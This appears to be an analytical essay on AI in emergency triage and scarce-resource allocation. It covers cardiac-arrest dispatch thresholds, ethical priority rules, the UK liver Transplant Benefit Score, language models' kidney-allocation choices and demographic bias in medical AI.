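The dispatchers' sensitivity is lower here than in the trial because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and those were probably easier to recognise. Fewer than one call in 100 was an arrest, so even a small gap in specificity produces many false alarms. If the model had replaced the dispatchers' judgement, it would have found about 83 more arrests and raised about 3,700 more false alarms, or roughly 44 for each additional arrest found.

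This result is from 2021, and later work has not changed the conclusion much. Lee and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial of AI in dispatch. They also describe two later evaluations of cardiac arrest detectors in live use, in which the software detected 86% and 84.5% of arrests. In one, it recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, only 17.1% of its alerts were correct, and the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions, a report that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier.

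### Is one more arrest worth 28 more ambulances?

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. On average, obeying every alert is worthwhile only if a missed arrest is at least 28 times as bad as a needless dispatch, which corresponds to a threshold of about a 3.4% probability of arrest.

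Whether 28 is too many depends on how often recognition saves a life. Many patients in cardiac arrest die even if the dispatcher recognises it, and some survive even if the dispatcher doesn't. If recognition saves one patient in 20, recognising the 54 arrests would save about three lives, with more than 500 ambulances sent for each. How much each dispatch strains the service is also uncertain. Some of the 1,519 callers may already have been getting an ambulance at a lower priority, so the alert would only have sped it up. But a full response also requires a physician-staffed vehicle, which is probably harder to replace.

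The 54 missed arrests and the model's higher sensitivity measure different things. The 54 are the arrests that dispatchers missed among the 654 in the trial, 22 with the alert shown and 32 with it hidden. The model had flagged all 654, so the trial included no arrests that only a dispatcher noticed. The model's sensitivity was 7.5 percentage points higher than the dispatchers' across all 1,110 arrests, a difference of 83 arrests. That difference is the number that only the model caught minus the number that only a dispatcher caught.

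The 1,519 ambulances, by contrast, come from all the false alerts among the randomised calls. If dispatchers also missed some of the arrests that the researchers excluded, following the alerts would have sent fewer than 28 ambulances per missed arrest.

A service also can't use an average to decide where to set its threshold, because some alerts come from calls with very high scores and others from calls that barely passed it. The table below divides the 1,573 calls in Blomberg and colleagues' estimate into two halves by score. It uses real totals, but the division between the halves is invented.

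| | Arrests | Needless ambulances | Needless ambulances per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 44 | 742 | 17 |
| Lower-scoring half | 10 | 777 | 78 |
| All | 54 | 1,519 | 28 |

Suppose a service considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch. Obeying every alert would be better than obeying none, because it would mean 28 needless dispatches for each arrest found, which is fewer than 50. Obeying only the higher-scoring half would be better still, because the lower half produces 78 needless dispatches for each arrest found. The right threshold is the score at which one more alert is just worth obeying. Blomberg and colleagues report totals for a single preset threshold, so we can't find the right one from their figures.

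### When ambulances run short

The extra ambulances would have increased the number sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. That might harm almost nobody on a quiet night, but when every vehicle is busy, sending one to a caller who doesn't need it makes somebody else wait.

The formula can include this harm. Let *D* be the expected harm to other callers from having one vehicle fewer. They wait whether the alarm is true or false, so *D* is part of the cost of sending in both cases, and the rule becomes:

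*p* > (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *D*) / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a miss is weighted at 100 units and a false alarm at 2, the threshold is about 2% when there are vehicles to spare and *D* is zero. If *D* rises to 8 on New Year's Eve, the threshold rises to about 10%. Callers with the same 5% risk would then get an ambulance on a quiet night but not on New Year's Eve.

A fixed threshold would be worse for other people, even if raising it at busy times seems unfair to the caller whose case no longer meets it. On New Year's Eve, a fixed threshold would send ambulances to people with a 5% risk while people at much higher risk waited. A stronger objection to letting software raise the threshold automatically is that the service would classify fewer calls as urgent when it had too few ambulances, so the shortage might not show in its records. Publishing the threshold for each level of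 demand in advance would make the shortage harder to hide.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulates 500 patients who compete for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy serves patients whose risk is above a fixed threshold until the places run out, and another picks the patients who would benefit most. The policy based on benefit did 18–25% better, and its lead grew as places became scarcer. But the simulation only illustrates the reasoning and doesn't test it, because the patients weren't real and Ferzana scored both policies on the same kind of benefit that the better one was designed to maximise.

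The other randomised trial, from Sweden, offers some evidence from real shortages. Lee and colleagues report that dispatchers prioritised patients correctly 68.3% of the time with the software's risk assessments and 62.5% without them. They rate the trial's risk of bias as high, so this modest gain is uncertain.

### Thresholds that nobody set

Chatbots that advise patients also implicitly weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. To measure this weighting, Yamin and colleagues asked six language models, each at three reasoning settings, for the probability that the patient in a written scenario needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what the patient should do. A model that starts recommending emergency care at a probability of 10% behaves as though a miss is nine times as bad as a needless referral. This ratio differed widely between models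 and changed with the amount of reasoning, and clinicians could not easily have predicted it.

Yamin and colleagues also reanalysed the test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the tool, was good at ranking the scenarios by risk, so they blame much of the failure on the threshold for referral. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

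The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. Lowering a threshold normally produces more false alarms, and even at the same false alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than expected from GPT-5-mini's probabilities. The researchers also couldn't test the tool itself, and this analysis relies on the same four emergency scenarios as the 52% figure.

Telling a model the ratio doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not enough, and some smaller models hardly changed unless they reasoned first. A service that sets a ratio this way would need to check the resulting decisions.

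In psychiatric triage, chatbots mostly make the opposite error, over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, first released in April 2026 and since revised, tested them on 112 scenarios with four levels of urgency. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-triage. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most.

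That pattern suggests that the chatbots rank patients similarly but draw the boundaries between levels in different places. To test this, the researchers worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot, which might count its "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week". They then applied the rules to the chatbots' answers to reworded versions of the same scenarios. Average accuracy for the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none missed more emergencies.

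The rules may not work as well on new cases, since only the wording had changed. The researchers also chose them to maximise accuracy, which weights all errors equally. Some of the over-triage may come from the answer key. Clinicians clearly agreed on the urgency of 11 of the cases that the key labelled "within a week", but they rated five of these as more urgent, so a chatbot that agreed with them on those five would have been marked wrong.

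### Who should set the ratio?

If nobody else chooses a threshold, the system uses the developer's. Developers understand their model's scores, and regulators can test one threshold more easily than many local ones. But developers don't know how many ambulances a town has, and they aren't the ones harmed when an ambulance is late. They may also fear a lawsuit over a missed emergency more than complaints about needless referrals, which would give them reason to favour over-triage even where it fills emergency departments.

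Clinicians know better what each error does to a patient. Yamin and colleagues propose that the clinicians at a hospital state a ratio and review a modest sample of local cases, so that software can calculate the threshold. But Vickers and colleagues note that some doctors intervene more readily than others, and that a doctor may use a lower threshold for a patient with school-age children than for an older one. This flexibility makes sense for a biopsy, but a caller's chance of getting an ambulance shouldn't depend on who is on duty.

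Patients have a strong claim to choose which errors to accept when a false alarm mainly burdens them. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a "computer knows best" paternalism, in which software recommends whatever maximises life expectancy to a patient who would rather avoid pain. Software that reports a probability instead of a yes or no lets patients decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. Emergency callers can't be given the same choice, because most would set their threshold for a response close to zero, and the extra false alarms would burden other callers.

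Health authorities are responsible for both the callers who get an ambulance and those who wait, and they can change the trade-off between them by buying more ambulances. Stroke and sepsis protocols are already designed to allow more false alarms so that fewer cases are missed. Setting a single acceptable ratio of false alarms to missed cases for a whole region would apply the same standard to every caller, although error rates could still differ between groups. However, an authority short of money might quietly raise the threshold for sending an ambulance.

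The public pays for the service and suffers from both errors, and medical training cannot establish how many needless dispatches one missed arrest is worth. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI is an opportunity to make such values explicit instead of leaving them to medical professionals alone. But people's answers may depend on how the question is worded. Obeying every alert in Copenhagen would have meant 28 needless ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. The same result can be described as sending 2.7% more ambulances to recognise 54 more arrests. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes the policy sound much more attractive. A citizens' panel would need to hear both, along with an estimate of how many lives recognition saves, which the trial did not measure.

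For dispatch, the strongest argument is for having a health authority set the ratio after consulting the public, because it can be held accountable for the callers who wait as well as those who get help. It would need clinicians to explain how each error affects patients, and developers to show how many errors of each kind each possible threshold would produce. It should also publish the result in terms people can dispute, such as the number of needless ambulances it will send to find one more cardiac arrest.

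## Who should be served first when not everyone can be?

A threshold separates callers who need an urgent ambulance from those who don't, but it doesn't rank the urgent callers. A town with three urgent callers and one free ambulance still has to choose who gets it first. In the invented example below, the other two callers get help later.

| Caller | Risk of death if served later | Risk of death if served first | Years of life expected if they survive | Deaths prevented per 1,000 such callers served first | Life-years gained per 1,000 such callers served first |
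|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| B | 10% | 2% | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Caller A is in the most danger, so a service that puts urgency first sends the ambulance to A. A service that wants to save the most lives sends it to caller C, whose risk an ambulance would reduce the most. One that wants to save the most years of life sends it to caller B. All three services use the same predictions, and they would still disagree if the predictions were better. Software can't rank these callers until somebody gives it a rule or a mixture of rules.

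### The case for and against each rule

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that there are "no value-free medical criteria for allocation". A doctor can measure how ill a patient is, but this matters for allocation only if we have already decided that the sickest, or the most treatable, should come first. Persad and colleagues assess eight allocation rules and conclude that none is enough by itself.

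Emergency departments traditionally treat the sickest patients first. The best argument for this is that waiting is most dangerous for them, while somebody with a broken wrist can usually get the same care two hours later. The main objection is that ranking patients by urgency doesn't account for how much treatment would help them. Under this rule, A would get the ambulance even though it would do twice as much to keep C alive.

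Persad and colleagues have another reason for rejecting urgency, which applies when a shortage is permanent. If the sickest patient always gets the next donor liver, someone whose disease progresses slowly must wait until they are just as ill, and there may be no liver for them then either. This objection is weaker for ambulances, because one is usually free again within hours and can then go to the callers who waited.

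Saving the most lives treats every life as equally important, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. The best-known objection comes from Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines owning a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks who five deaths would be worse for, since each person who died would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer all five deaths.

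Taurek also supposes that the drug belongs to David, who needs all of it. David may surely keep it and save himself. Taurek argues that if David may do this, another owner may give the drug to him, so nobody has a duty to save the five. Taurek would rather flip a coin because, as Otsuka (2000) explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, a rule of saving the greater number gives the one person no chance.

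Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission to save himself doesn't extend to a stranger who loses nothing either way. Parfit also defends adding up harms to different people. Fifty headaches are worse than one for a person who has them all, and he sees no reason why fifty headaches in fifty people shouldn't also involve more suffering than one. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On his view, giving weight to the number of people affected expresses equal concern for each of them.

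Taurek's argument might seem stronger for a public ambulance service, since everyone pays for it. He imagines that David and the five others jointly fund a rescue service. He argues that the service should flip a coin, because it would be unfair to make David pay for rescuers who would always save the five. Parfit answers that the same reasoning would require a coin flip between the five people's lives and David's umbrella. He thinks the five should instead pay David's share.

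People who don't yet know which caller they will be also have a reason to prefer saving the most lives. If they are equally likely to be A, B or C, their risk of death is 18.3% when A goes first, 17.3% when B does and 16.7% when C does. A lottery among the three gives 17.4%. But someone with a lifelong illness that responds poorly to treatment can expect to be A in most emergencies, and so has less reason to agree to a rule that saves the most lives.

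Counting life-years is appealing because, if a longer life is better, saving 40 years does more good than saving five. The objection is that this ignores who gets the years. C might be 85 and B 40, but C might also be 40 and have a disease that shortens life. In that case C is already worse off, and under this rule C also has to wait. Some health systems also adjust life-years for quality. A British measure rates a year with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of a healthy year. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does.

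Prioritarianism means giving priority to the worst off, but who is worst off depends on the period we consider. A is worst off tonight, but over a whole life the worst-off person is the one who would die youngest, probably B. The best argument for putting the young first is that they would otherwise die having had the least life. Everyone ages, so the same rule that disadvantages people at 65 favoured them at 25. Applied strictly, though, the rule would mean saving a two-month-old baby before a 20-year-old, which most people find wrong, and favouring young patients whom treatment could barely help.

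A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt. But it also chooses by luck between a patient who could gain 40 years of life and one who could gain four months. A more modest use is to break near-ties. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that the number of people saved matters, but that the value of tossing a coin may outweigh a very small difference, such as between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. A dispatch service could use a lottery when the difference between two callers' predicted benefits is smaller than the model's usual error.

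First come, first served needs very little information, and it spares doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another who arrives later. But it favours people who can get help quickly. A caller who struggles to explain the problem in English may join the queue later than a neighbour who fell ill at the same moment.

Persad and colleagues also consider giving priority to people who are useful to others, such as nurses who could return to work in a pandemic, and to people who have made sacrifices, such as past organ donors. They would use both principles only in special circumstances. Their proposal, the "complete lives system", combines youth, prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries, and adds usefulness in public health emergencies. People aged roughly 15 to 40 would have the best chance of treatment. Babies would have a lower chance, partly because they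 have not yet formed plans that an early death would cut short.

Persad and his co-authors call this a framework rather than an algorithm, and they don't give exact weights. Software needs them. Suppose a service scores each caller by adding the fall in risk that prompt treatment would bring to *w* times the risk without it:

- A: 5 + 30*w*
- B: 8 + 10*w*
- C: 10 + 20*w*

C comes first if *w* is below 0.5, and A if it is above. Two services could agree that both urgency and benefit matter and still send the ambulance to different people.

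### How a training target picks a rule

When developers choose what a model should predict, they often choose a priority rule without discussing it. A model that predicts deterioration gives A the highest score. If the service sends its ambulance to whoever scores highest, it is ranking by urgency, whether or not anyone decided that it should. This would be true even if the model's predictions were perfect.

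Deterioration is a convenient target for prediction because hospital records show which patients died or went to intensive care. CHARTWatch, the Toronto hospital program, estimates the risk of those two outcomes. Its score suits an alarm that calls a doctor to the bedside, but using it to allocate a hospital's last intensive care bed would be a different decision. Combining outcomes also requires a value judgment, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts, as the developers of the Swedish ambulance model did.

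To rank callers by lives saved, a model has to predict each caller's risk of dying both with and without prompt treatment, which is harder than predicting deterioration. Ranking by life-years also requires predicting how long each survivor will live.

Developers must also decide how far ahead to count life-years, and that choice can determine who gets the ambulance, even if it looks like mere statistical caution. If they trust their survival predictions for only five years, the model counts at most five years of life for each caller. Serving 1,000 callers like B would then gain 400 life-years instead of 3,200, while the figure for C would still be 500, so C would be served before B. B would come first again only if the limit were longer than 6.25 years.

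### A score for donor livers

Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which manages organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used the Transplant Benefit Score to rank patients when offering livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. The score estimates how much longer a patient would survive over the next five years with a transplant than without one. Surgeons can decline an offer, and NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records one patient who was offered 34 livers.

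*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and a comparison over time can't separate its effects from those of the score.

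Younger patients complained about longer waits. In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that they waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHSBT replied that it was making hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Under any rule that considers urgency, patients who can safely wait should do so, so a longer wait doesn't prove unfairness. The question is whether the score correctly identified who could wait and estimated what they stood to gain.

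Researchers examined this using records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit and representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25–49 had equally severe liver disease on standard measures but received very different scores.

| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
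| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups' predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same because the model counts only five years (about 1,826 days), and most transplant patients of any age live that long. The difference in scores therefore comes almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant. The model is meant to measure benefit, but it mostly ranks these age groups by urgency.

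Two hypothetical patients show how much the limit matters. A 62-year-old would live nine months without a transplant and 15 years with one. A 35-year-old would live two years and four months without one and 35 years with one. Counting only the first five years, the older patient gains about 4.3 years and the younger one about 2.7. Over a lifetime, the older patient gains about 14 years and the younger one about 33.

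Whether this wrongs younger patients depends partly on the predictions. If older patients with equally damaged livers do die much sooner, there is a case for treating them first, especially if the younger ones will get a liver later. But past treatment can distort waiting-list records. Doctors may have given transplants quickly to the young patients who were deteriorating fastest, which would make young patients in general look safer than they were. The Edinburgh researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might limit the score's accuracy. They also found that older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when their disease was too mild to meet the normal minimum for joining the list.

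PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to an official review of the scheme, explains that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. More data now exist, and the organisations want the score to give more weight to years beyond the fifth. They also want it to include quality of life while waiting. One patient, aged 46 at transplant, described an itch that made sleep almost impossible, and a score based only on survival gives no weight to two years of such symptoms.

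The scheme already makes some allowance for patients whose need the score captures poorly. It randomly assigns about 10% of the livers that reach the stage for non-emergency patients to a separate group with unusual conditions. The patient with the itch was listed in this group. The scheme still ranks mostly by predicted benefit, and somebody had to decide that the random share should be 10%.

Since 2018, NHSBT has updated the estimates behind the score, in October 2022, and stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, in May 2023. Neither change removed the five-year limit, which the charities were still objecting to in April 2025. NHSBT's records also show how technical choices can alter the order of patients. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* paper on updating the estimates traces some unexpected results to which year's patients were used as the baseline. In September 2019, an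 untested software change affected, for eight days, which patients appeared on the matching list.

Such effects are hard for a patient to detect. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, argue that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis for an allocation. The charities said the weight of each factor was unclear and asked for peer review of the calculation. Publishing the formula would help specialists, but patients also need to be told the rule behind it in words they can understand and dispute, such as "We count how many of the next five years a transplant would add."

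### Ventilators in the pandemic

In 2020 hospitals feared they would have too few ventilators for their Covid-19 patients. Many American protocols for rationing ventilators used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives points for how badly six organ systems are working. In an ordinary emergency department, a high severity score moves a patient forward, but among patients who needed a ventilator, these protocols usually gave priority to those with low scores, because those patients seemed more likely to survive.

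The protocols differed on what else should count. New York's guidelines, written in 2015 for an influenza pandemic, used a lottery to choose between patients in the same priority group. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh also took into account illnesses likely to shorten life after recovery, and used age to break ties. Disability groups objected that judgements about long-term survival could exclude people who would have survived the infection, and critics warned that severity scores could be racially biased.

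Most of these plans never had to decide between real patients, so they are better evidence of how officials thought than of how well any rule works. They do show that a rule can apply several principles in a fixed order, such as the chance of survival first and a lottery only for ties. A fixed order avoids having to say how many years of life are worth one point of urgency. But it also means that a tiny difference in the chance of survival outweighs any difference in age, unless the protocol groups similar chances together.

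The pandemic also interrupted Britain's liver scheme. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, a transplant centre that was offered a liver could give it to any clinically urgent patient instead of the one the score had selected. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that surgeons carried out 140 non-emergency adult liver transplants during that time. A rule designed for one level of scarcity may not suit another, and an automated system needs someone with the authority to suspend it.

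### What language models choose

Someone who asks a language model which patient should come first will get an answer, even if the model's developers never chose a rule for deciding. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with those of people in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney.

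When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with people less when the patients differed in how many dependants they had. Most people favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

The larger differences appeared when one patient had an advantage on one trait and a disadvantage on another. The 289 people in one of the earlier studies usually gave age more weight than drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. These four models each chose by a single trait, as a protocol with a strict order of priorities would require, although nobody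 had written such a protocol.

The models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, while people did so fairly often. This uniformity would matter if many hospitals used the same model. If 60% of doctors would choose one kind of patient and 40% another, patients of the less favoured kind would sometimes get the kidney from doctors, but never from a model that always follows the majority.

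After Dickerson and colleagues trained the model Qwen-3-14B on 3,960 choices by 132 people, it correctly predicted 77% of those people's other choices, up from 58%. Trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but mostly in cases where the person had not, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 newer models on the narrower question of whether a patient's past should count against them when two patients need the same kidney. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or used drugs, which may have contributed to the disease, while Patient A did none of these things. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

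The models and people gave almost the same average rating of B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they differed sharply on who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, compared with only 9.4% of answers from models using extended reasoning and 24.7% from the other models. Most models chose at random almost every time. The models also rated a decision based on B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9.

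The models recognized B's responsibility even when they did not act on it. Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that had rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random. Most acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside in the name of fairness or equal treatment. This reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but it fits the unfairness ratings. The models also blamed B much less if B could not have known about the health risk, while people's answers hardly changed.

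These results seem to contradict the earlier study, in which models favoured lighter drinkers and avoided coin flips. The newer models still chose at random when the option was called "flip a coin", so different wording doesn't explain the contradiction. Hosseini and colleagues point to the newer scenario, in which the patients are otherwise identical and the behaviour has no further medical effect on the choice. In the earlier questions, a model could have treated drinking as a sign that a transplant would work less well. The newer models may also have been trained differently, and the two studies don't separate these explanations.

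Both studies used short invented cases, and neither tested a system that allocates real organs. But they show that the choice of model can determine the rule for deciding who is served first. A transplant team that asked one of the newer models to choose between a former drinker and a lifelong abstainer would probably get a lottery, whether or not the team favored one.

### Should software copy public opinion?

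When a model's choices differ from the public's, researchers often call this misalignment, which implies that the model should change. The democratic argument for consulting the public about thresholds applies here too, and people are more likely to accept a loss under a rule that reflects their values.

But the majority can be wrong about what should count. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines by considering patients' social worth as well as their health, and they favoured parents and churchgoers. Critics wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure. A model trained on the committees' decisions might have matched local opinion very well, but it would have applied the same prejudices faster and more consistently.

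Past drinking is a harder case, because thoughtful people disagree about it. Some think that people who knowingly damage their health should have lower priority when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Others reply that addiction and poverty limit people's choices, that doctors can't investigate everyone's past fairly, and that we don't punish other kinds of recklessness with death. A service can avoid part of the dispute by considering only how much each patient would benefit from treatment. It would then take continued drinking into account if it would make a transplant fail, but wouldn't have to judge who deserves one. Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human majority is right either.

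Public preferences are also hard to determine. Participants in both kidney studies came mostly from Western countries and chose quickly between short descriptions. Making people choose between two patients can show which traits they favour, but not whether they would defend a policy based on those traits to someone who loses by it. Discussion may produce more considered answers. Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* describes research in which small groups discussed four patients competing for care. The groups seemed to want a mixture of helping those in need, doing the most good and reducing inequality.

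Public opinion is better used to choose between defensible rules than to predict each answer. A health authority could first exclude traits such as religion and social standing, whatever a survey finds. It could then ask a citizens' panel how much weight to give urgency, survival and length of life, and show the panel which callers each set of weights would leave waiting. Persad and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system, but that a fair procedure alone can't make the result just. A panel might still choose badly, so the patients its rule places last should be able to challenge it.

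## Do some groups get worse decisions than others?

A fair rule for ranking patients can still produce unfair results if the software wrongly estimates how ill some of them are. Suppose an ambulance service gives priority to the callers in most danger, but its software underestimates the danger of heart attacks in women. Women having heart attacks would then wait longer than men in equal danger, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Software can make such errors because it was designed to predict the wrong outcome, learned from poor data on some groups, or uses measurements that are less accurate for some people.

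### Where unequal errors come from

Many American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and three co-authors, examined a widely used product that scored patients by their predicted health care costs. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

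The software predicted costs accurately, according to SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study. The scores were unfair because the developers chose cost as the target, so more accurate predictions would not have made the scores fairer.

Poor data can cause unequal errors even when a model is trained to predict the right thing. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections and counted how often the models labelled ill people as healthy. In the largest collection, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It also happened more often to Hispanic women than to white women.

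A shortage of images may explain some of this, since only about 6% of the patients in that collection were Hispanic. But women made up 48% of it and still fared worse than men. Errors in the labels may also contribute. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists missed disease more often in some groups, the models would have learned to miss it too.

The pattern varied between collections. In the smallest, men and people over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, though the figure for the over-80s came from very few images. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), a published response, describes possible biases in the datasets that make such comparisons hard to interpret. Large gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025)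 reports that one model's rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Biased measurement is a particular problem in triage, because the usual measure of urgency is a nurse's judgement. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit that compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million visits with the care each patient needed. In the audit, 3.3% of patients were under-triaged, meaning they were rated less urgent than they were. Black patients were under-triaged about 19% more often than white patients, and Black men 41% more often than white women.

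These gaps are small in absolute terms. If 3.3% of patients in one group are under-triaged, a rate 19% higher in another group means about six more under-triaged patients in every 1,000. But a developer who trains software on nurses' ratings gives it those mistakes as correct answers, and testing the software against the same ratings won't reveal them. Instruments can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can read too high in people with darker skin, so software that relies on these readings may rate them as less ill than they are.

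### Changing only who the patient is

Researchers test whether a patient's identity affects a language model's decisions by giving it the same case several times and changing only the demographic details. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two cases in each pair had the same symptoms and vital signs, but one described a man and the other a woman, with invented names to match. Five models rated the urgency of every case, and each rated the man and the woman differently in at least 9.9% of pairs.

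DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias. It gave the man and the woman different ratings in 12% of pairs, rating the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 4%. The imbalance was largest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 had no clear imbalance.

A model may change its rating because it is inconsistent rather than biased. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, the most of any model. Young and Matthews also ran the test with name, age and gender removed, which should have left the two versions of each case almost identical. Nemotron still gave different ratings in 63.5% of pairs, so much of its apparent sensitivity to gender was probably noise. DeepSeek still changed its rating in 11.9% of pairs, but now equally often in each direction. The imbalance in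 the direction of changes is therefore better evidence of gender bias than the total number of changes.

Some models favour groups that usually get worse care. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models real emergency cases in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. For the same symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average priority level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means higher priority. White men had the lowest priority, or tied for it, in three of the seven models. The researchers suggest that companies' safety training may have caused this by accident, but they could not test that. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant differences by race or sex.

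*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Extra care can also do harm, because an unneeded procedure carries risks and a doctor who looks for a psychiatric cause may take longer to find a physical one.

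The pattern in mental health has persisted in newer systems. *new model old risks sociodemographic bias and adversarial hallucinations vulnerability* found that GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, while the older GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that answers American physicians' questions from the medical literature. Its triage and treatment advice was consistent across groups, so a hospital that audited only triage would have missed the disparity in mental health screening. The tool recommended screening for homeless patients in 78–87% of responses, compared with 9% when the case gave no background.

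### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. In each group, a system finds 80% of the people who are ill, and half of the people it flags are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
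| False alarms among healthy people | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

A healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A. This follows from arithmetic alone. If *d* is the share of the group with the disease, then:

false alarm rate = sensitivity × *d* / (1 − *d*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

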